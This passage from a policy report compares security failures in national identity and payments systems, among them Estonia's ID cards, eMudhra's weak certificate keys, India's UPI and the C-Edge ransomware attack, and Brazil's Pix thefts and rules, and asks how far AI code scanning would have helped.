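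The response was also flawed. Estonia kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October, eight weeks after the warning. Arnis Paršovs, whose doctoral thesis examined the card's security, told the University of Tartu that the country does not investigate such incidents well enough and that very similar ones have happened again. He considers the card much more secure in several respects than the phone-based logins, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, and thinks criminals choose easier routes than attacking it. Phishing attacks on users of the phone-based logins cost dozens of people money every month. An operator that moves people to a fallback during an emergency may therefore be moving them to a login that criminals already know how to abuse.

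Spain had the same problem. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spanish police deactivated the certificates of electronic identity cards made since April 2015, and cites a newspaper's prediction that more than 17 million cards could be affected. One supplier's mistake had affected several countries, none of which had much power over the supplier. The authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* suggests that governments combine their influence when they develop, buy and certify such technology. Middle powers could sensibly do this together, since a shared requirement to test keys and report flaws promptly costs far less than a shared AI model.

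### India's weak certificates in October 2026

Another failure involving secret keys came to light in October 2026, when a researcher found that eight of the signing keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were extremely weak. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that a website is what it claims to be, and eMudhra was one of the few Indian companies that the main browsers trusted to do this. The incident did not involve Aadhaar, but people can use a government login safely only if their browser can tell the real site from a copy.

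Each secret key should have been a random 384-bit number, which allows about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one key was the number 4, while others were 56 and 115. In this kind of encryption, the public key is a fixed point on a curve, added to itself as many times as the secret number. Anyone could therefore have tried the first few hundred numbers until one gave the published key, and then created certificates for any website.

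eMudhra had made the keys at a formal ceremony in April 2025, and blamed an error in a script that created weak keys alongside the intended ones (Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026)). Nobody noticed the weak keys for 18 months, and they passed two independent audits in that time. Six of the eight could be used to authenticate websites and two to authenticate software, according to Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*. An attacker could have used the last two to make malicious programs look as if they came from a trusted publisher.

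A scan would probably have worked here, because eMudhra had the script, which was presumably short, and had every reason to check it. An open-weight model might well have been enough. Comparing each new public key with those produced by small numbers would have been even simpler, and takes a fraction of a second. The two audits also weaken the case for relying on audits alone, as UIDAI does with its partners. An auditor who confirms that the company followed its procedure will miss a fault in the procedure itself.

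Google, Mozilla and Apple limited the damage by blocking the certificates in their browsers. eMudhra, which found no evidence of misuse, says it revoked them within 14 hours of learning of the problem. But many other products have their own lists of trusted certificates, and most organisations have no record of where those lists are. The certificates were due to expire in April 2040, so old devices that never check for revocations could continue to accept them for years.

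eMudhra then announced that it would leave the global website-certificate business. Indian websites now have even fewer domestic suppliers that foreign browser makers will trust. A state can host its login on its own soil and write all the code itself, yet still depend on companies in California to tell citizens' browsers that the site is genuine.

### How the responses differed

The table applies the four questions to the failures with the best records.

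| Failure | What failed | Who found it | Would a code scan have caught it? | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar's partners | UIDAI's supervision | National auditor | Only if partners had handed over their code | The database gives only yes-or-no answers; new readers |
| Duplicate Aadhaar numbers | Biometric capture and matching | UIDAI and residents | No | UIDAI cancelled the numbers |
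| Estonian cards | A supplier's key-making software | Academics | Not a scan of Estonia's own code | Remote renewal, time stamps, a second login |
| eMudhra's certificates | A script for making keys | Outside researcher | Probably | Browser blocks and revocation |

Outsiders found most of these problems, so an operator's willingness to listen to outsiders matters as much as its own tools. Estonia told the public within a week of the academics' warning. UIDAI withheld its security files from the national auditor. After the eMudhra incident, India's IT ministry accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", although the government's cyber agency, CERT-In, was warning that the weak keys could lead to stolen passwords and financial fraud.

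The two countries also differ in how much of their identity systems they run themselves. In March 2021 UIDAI had 349 staff, most of them outsourced or on loan from other bodies, and had issued 1.29 billion identity numbers. A contractor, HCL Infosystems, managed its data centres and other technology. Contractors can do this work well, but UIDAI needs enough experts of its own to notice when they don't. Estonia used contractors too, but the repair its authority led involved far fewer people and services, so its success is only modest evidence that a country the size of India could do the same.

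Estonia also had the advantage of being able to give every affected cardholder a new key, whereas UIDAI cannot replace anyone's fingerprints. Aadhaar holders can lock their biometrics or use a temporary number instead of their permanent one, which helps those who know about these features. To protect everyone else, UIDAI has to prevent copies of fingerprints from leaking or make sure that stolen copies don't work.

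Estonia's response time is the least reassuring part of its record for 2026. The country took 65 days from the academics' warning to suspend the certificates, and for most of that time the public knew that the chips had a flaw. Attackers now have models that can help them work out the details of a flaw from such an announcement. eMudhra could revoke its keys within hours because other companies already offered replacements, whereas Estonia had to build and test its replacement first. To match eMudhra's speed, an identity operator needs a second type of key that its cards and every connected bank and ministry already accept.

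## What the record of national payments systems shows

Payments operators have far less time to respond than Estonia had with its weak identity cards, because a thief who can send payment orders can steal money within seconds. The best-documented attacks in India and Brazil hit companies connected to the central switch, while the switch itself kept running.

### From the payer's app to settlement

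An instant-payments network moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, at any hour. Paying a shop takes five steps.

1. The payer scans the shop's code or enters its phone number, and a directory links this to the shop's account.
2. The payer approves the payment with a PIN or fingerprint. The payer's bank checks the approval, the balance and any signs of fraud.
3. The bank sends a payment order to the central switch, which checks it and passes it to the shop's bank.
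4. The shop's bank confirms that it can credit the account.
5. The banks settle, meaning that money moves between the banks themselves, and the shop gets a confirmation.

Brazil's central bank settles each payment on the country's Pix network immediately by moving money between accounts that members hold with it. In India, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the switch that routes UPI payments between banks. The shop receives the money within seconds, but the banks settle with each other later in batches. The payer may approve the payment in a UPI app from a company such as Google, which doesn't hold the money.

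Smaller institutions often connect to payments systems through a technology supplier that passes on their messages. An attacker who takes control of a supplier's systems may be able to send payment orders in the names of all its clients.

Staff may have hours to cancel a suspicious order when a transfer is slow, but a thief can pass an instant payment through several accounts before anyone looks. A Brazilian bank that receives a suspicious Pix payment can still hold it for up to 72 hours, and victims can claim refunds through a central mechanism. Until 2026 that mechanism followed stolen money only to the first account, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). It can now trace the money through several accounts, but it can return only what the thieves have left in them.

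### UPI's scale, outages and scams

UPI handled over 21 billion payments in December 2025, worth more than ₹27 trillion, according to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), an Indian government briefing. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) gives 24.72 billion for November 2026, slightly fewer than in October. That is an average of about 824 million a day. At that rate, an hour's outage would stop about 34 million payments.

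Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments but only 9.6% of their value, and the average UPI payment was ₹1,297, or about $15 (IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026)). A separate system for large transfers carried 68.3% of the value. If UPI failed, people would quickly have trouble buying food or fuel, but most of the money moving between banks and large companies would still get through.

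UPI has also failed without being attacked. It had several nationwide outages in March and April 2025, and NPCI traced the one on 12 April to banks that flooded the switch with requests to check whether payments had gone through. Limiting how many requests each bank can send is a better remedy for that kind of outage than searching the code for security flaws.

Many criminals steal through UPI by deceiving its users. In a typical scam, a caller persuades someone to enter a PIN to "receive" money, but entering it actually approves a payment. *Ten Years of UPI* (2026), from the American policy institute CSIS, cites a 2024 survey in which as many as 57% of Indians believed that friends or family had fallen for an online payment scam. That figure reflects beliefs about other people, so it is a poor estimate of the fraud rate, but it suggests that the problem is common.

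A scan would find nothing wrong in these cases, because the software carries out a payment the customer approved. In April 2026 India let payment companies match their checks to the risk of each payment and moved more responsibility for fraud from customers to the companies and banks. This should help, since a bank that pays for fraud has more reason to question an unusual transfer, but it may also lead banks to block more legitimate payments.

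### The attack on C-Edge

In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small cooperative and rural banks in India. KPMG (2024) traced the attack's likely starting point to a misconfigured Jenkins server at a partner company, Brontoo Technology Solutions. Developers use Jenkins to build and release software.

NPCI cut C-Edge off from its retail payment systems. NPCI's *Interruption in retail payments* (2024), a notice of 31 July, described C-Edge as only "possibly" affected, so NPCI acted before it was certain. But according to KPMG, NPCI had learned of the ransomware attack on 26 July, five days before the notice. PTI's *NPCI re-establishes connectivity with C-Edge after ransomware attack* (2024) reported that customers of about 300 lenders were affected, and that some had been unable to withdraw cash or make UPI payments since 29 July.

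NPCI reconnected C-Edge on 1 August, after an outside forensic firm checked its systems. NPCI (2024) reported that the damage was limited to C-Edge's data centre and had not reached the banks' infrastructure.

NPCI isolated the affected banks, which accounted for only 0.5–1% of India's payment volume, and so protected the rest of the system. Those banks' customers went without basic services for up to four days. A second route to the switch, through another supplier, would have kept services running for many of them, provided the banks' account records were not also inaccessible at C-Edge.

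In 2026, NPCI asked to use Mythos to search UPI itself. That search would not have covered the settings of a server at a supplier's partner. Someone would have had to check that server, and an ordinary configuration check might have been enough.

### Brazil's thefts through suppliers

In 2025 Pix handled nearly 80 billion payments worth over R$35 trillion. C&M Software was one of the companies that connected financial institutions to it. Early on 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's systems to take money from the settlement accounts that at least six institutions held at the central bank, according to *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025), a report by LACNIC, Latin America's internet-address registry. The thieves, who police say had bribed an employee for login details, moved some of the money into cryptocurrency.

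The thieves prepared for weeks. In May the employee ran commands that gave them remote access, according to LACNIC's *The Perfect Storm* (2025). On 11 June somebody registered a company that later received R$45 million of the stolen money. C&M therefore had more than a month to notice the remote access.

The night itself went much faster. LACNIC's *Ataque billonario al sistema financiero brasileño* (2025) gives a timeline for BMP, one of the institutions robbed.

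| Time on 30 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | An executive at another bank tells BMP about an incoming Pix payment of R$18 million |
| 05:00 | BMP contacts C&M |
| 07:00 | BMP stops the fraudulent payments |
| Later that day | The central bank temporarily disconnects C&M |

BMP learned of the theft from an outsider and then took three hours to stop it. The central bank has since acknowledged that some institutions approve large payments outside business hours without checking them carefully.

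Nobody has published a firm total for the theft. Campos (2025) reported that week, in *PF tem condições de esclarecer golpe*, that a São Paulo police official called it the largest of its kind in Brazil's history but would not give an exact sum. The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack* (2026) puts it at more than R$800 million ($152 million), taken from at least eight institutions. LACNIC's report gives two figures for BMP's loss alone, R$400 million and R$541 million, of which R$160 million (30–40%) was recovered. In October 2025 the federal police opened a second phase of their investigation, with orders to freeze up to R$640 million in assets (Correio Braziliense, 2025). That limit is a poor guide to how much victims will get back.

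Accounts of the cause also differ. The Paypers blames "vulnerabilities" in C&M's software, while C&M says the thieves tricked people and used valid login details. The police account supports C&M on this point. But BTW Media's *Pix after hours* rightly objects that C&M's explanation leaves open whether the company controlled privileged access well enough and watched for unusual payments. If one employee's login can help thieves move hundreds of millions of reais, the system is badly designed even if the code has no flaws. A strong model or a competent auditor might have pointed this out after reviewing the design.

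Attackers got in through a different technology supplier in September. Banco do Brasil said it had blocked suspicious transfers sent to it (O Bastidor, 2025). A receiving bank can stop part of a theft even after the sending side has failed to stop it.

In June, the central bank's own systems carried out the thieves' orders as if they were genuine. The bank says that nobody has ever successfully attacked those systems, which may be true but offers limited reassurance.

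### The central bank's new rules

Brazil tightened its rules within months, mainly through two resolutions in September 2025 that Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) presented to the industry. The most important change was a limit of R$15,000 (about $2,850) per Pix payment for institutions that connect through a technology supplier or that the central bank has not authorised. The settlement system automatically rejects larger payments from these institutions.

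A thief could take R$541 million in about 30 payments of R$18 million each. Under the R$15,000 limit, the same theft would require more than 36,000 payments, or over three every second for three hours. A program could send that many, but monitoring software should easily spot them at four in the morning. The limit works whether the thief has a stolen password, an accomplice or a zero-day. Most people will not notice it, since 71% of Pix payments are for R$100 or less, but it is a nuisance for companies with large bills that bank with small institutions.

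The other rules deal with detection and with weak members.

| Problem | New measure |
|---|---|
| Institutions notice too late that their settlement account is emptying | Since December 2025, automatic warnings about low balances and unusual movements, and a way for institutions to block the account themselves |
| Lightly supervised companies take part in Pix | The central bank moved the deadline for seeking authorisation from December to May 2026 |
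| Members ignore orders to fix problems | Daily fines of R$10,000 to R$200,000, for up to 60 days |
| Excluded members soon return | They must wait five years to reapply instead of one |

The central bank can also suspend a member, but considers this too slow in some cases and too harsh in others. It therefore plans milder measures, such as limiting the size of a member's payments or the hours when it can make them. If NPCI had had a similar option in 2024, it could have limited C-Edge's banks to small payments, and their customers might have kept some service. With ransomware spreading, though, a full disconnection was probably safer.

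The central bank also plans to train a machine-learning model to estimate, in real time, how likely each Pix payment is to be fraudulent. It would use its records of all Pix payments and confirmed frauds, which no foreign AI company has. Like India's biometric matching, this is a narrow task that does not need a frontier model. The central bank has not promised to share the scores with banks. It first wants to know whether the model is accurate enough and whether the law allows sharing them.

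Supplier rules also became stricter. C&M Software (2026) says it met all the requirements and invested in security, but decided after a strategic review to stop supplying these services in Brazil. If other suppliers follow, those that remain will each connect more institutions, and a break-in at one of them could do more damage.

All this requires staff, and the central bank employees who run Pix warned in their *Carta aberta dos servidores* (August 2025) that shortages of people and money were creating growing risks that they could not reduce quickly enough. They were campaigning for a constitutional amendment to secure the bank's resources, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Still, the central bank has since taken on more supervision, and new rules have little effect without enough staff to enforce them.

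### Attacks since frontier models arrived

The thefts continued in 2026. Banco do Nordeste suspended Pix in January after an attack on one of its suppliers. BTG Pactual, a large investment bank, later suspended it after an $18 million attack. In July police said they had prevented a R$500 million fraud against the banking system (Jornal de Brasília's *PCDF impede fraude de R$ 500 milhões ao sistema bancário nacional* (2026)). None of this shows that attackers had started to use AI.

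Two later cases are more relevant. In November the security company ZenoX reported that a group calling itself RedScanner had used commercial AI agents to attack at least 40 Brazilian financial institutions and public bodies. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Operação criminosa atinge mais de 40 instituições financeiras no Brasil* (2026), the group left its server open to the internet, and ZenoX found more than 7,000 files there, including transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts are good evidence that the group used AI, but the number of victims comes from ZenoX, which sells security services.

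On 1 December Brazil's federal police searched two addresses over a series of attacks on banks, and had a warrant for one arrest. They suspect that the attackers used Artex, an AI tool designed to help security professionals find weaknesses. *PF desarticula esquema de invasões a bancos* (Grandi, 2026) also reports an FBI warning from November that people with limited technical skills had used Artex to gain privileged access less than three hours after identifying a target.

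The known loss was about R$3 million, less than 0.4% of The Paypers' total for the C&M theft, and the police said customers' accounts were not affected. Both public and private institutions reported attacks (Laboissière, 2026, *PF investiga ataques cibernéticos a instituições financeiras*). According to the police, the attackers compromised login systems, extracted data and made fraudulent payments. They could have used new flaws, old flaws or stolen passwords, and the police have not said which.

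So far these cases suggest that AI lets less skilled criminals attack more banks, but not that it has made the largest thefts larger. The small loss might mean that Brazil's new rules worked, that this group was not very capable, or that investigators have yet to find the rest of the money.

### Identity and payments incidents together

The table uses the same four questions to compare the best-documented incidents in both kinds of system. It also includes a small leak from April 2026, when faults in the systems of the lender Credifit exposed data linked to Pix keys (phone numbers and other identifiers that stand for an account). Banco Central do Brasil (2026) reported that nobody had accessed confidential data.

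| Incident | What failed | Who noticed | Would a code scan have caught it? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar's partners, audited to 2019 | Supervision of partners | National auditor | Only with the partners' code | Yes-or-no answers, new readers |
| Duplicate Aadhaar numbers | Biometric capture and matching | UIDAI and residents | No | Cancelled numbers |
| Estonian cards, 2017 | A supplier's code | Academics | Only a scan of the supplier's code | New keys, time stamps, a second login |
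| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | A script | Outside researcher | Probably | Browser blocks, revocation |
| UPI scams, continuing | Deceived customers | Usually the victims | No | Banks' checks, new liability rules |
| C-Edge, 2024 | Probably settings at a supplier's partner | Not clear | Unlikely, but a check of settings might have | Disconnection |
| C&M, 2025 | A bribed insider and valid login details | Another bank | Unlikely | Disconnection, partial recovery |
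| Credifit, April 2026 | Faults in one member's systems | Not clear | Possibly | Little data exposed |
| Brazilian banks, December 2026 | Login systems, possibly attacked with AI | The banks | Not clear | Not clear |

Faulty code clearly caused two of the nine failures, both in identity systems. It may have contributed to Credifit's leak and the December attacks. The other failures call for different remedies. An operator can make stolen login details less useful by requiring a second device or a second person to approve large payments. Requiring a second person also makes bribery harder, since the thieves would need two accomplices. Delays and warnings give deceived customers time to reconsider. Payment limits and a second connection reduce the harm a weak supplier can do.

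### Using this record to decide now

These nine incidents were chosen because they were documented, so they are not a representative sample and don't show that flaws in code account for two-ninths of the risk. Most of them also happened before AI made flaws easy to find. The C&M thieves could bribe an employee, so they had little need for a zero-day. If finding a flaw becomes cheaper and less risky than bribery, more criminals will exploit flaws.

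Even if flaws became easy to find, however, a thief would need more than a flaw. The C&M group also needed accounts to receive the money and a way to turn it into cryptocurrency before the banks froze it. Those steps still limit how much criminals can steal, even with a very good model. A hostile state that wants to stop payments rather than steal money doesn't need them, so a flaw in the switch may be enough. Past thefts provide little evidence of how likely that is.

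Like the identity record, the payments record omits undetected spying, because the accounts still balance after someone copies payment data. Brazil's central bank can only rule out attacks that it would have detected. Even if it would have detected every attack, the record is short, since Pix was only about five years old at the end of 2025. If attackers had a 20% chance of breaking into the central systems each year, Pix would still have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without a breach.

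Attackers also adapt. Suppliers appear so often in this record partly because they were the easiest way in, and Brazil has now made them less profitable to attack. The R$15,000 limit does not apply to large banks with their own connections, so thieves have more reason to target them. The October flaws in PHP, which affected Japanese banking systems among many others, show that faults in shared code can already disrupt finance, though they have not featured in the large Pix thefts.

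The record is therefore a better guide to limiting losses than to deciding how much to spend on finding flaws. Payment limits, quick disconnection and a second route to the switch would have helped in several of these incidents, and would work just as well against an attacker exploiting a new flaw. The value of a better model depends on how many serious flaws remain in an operator's private code, which the operator can't learn from a list of past thefts. It can get a rough idea by scanning part of its code with the best model it can use.

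Better public records would also help other countries see when criminals begin moving from bribes and stolen passwords to flaws in code. Brazil's central bank publishes notices of leaks involving Pix keys, such as Credifit's, because the rules of Pix require openness about them. It could publish a similar notice after every large theft, stating how the attackers got in.
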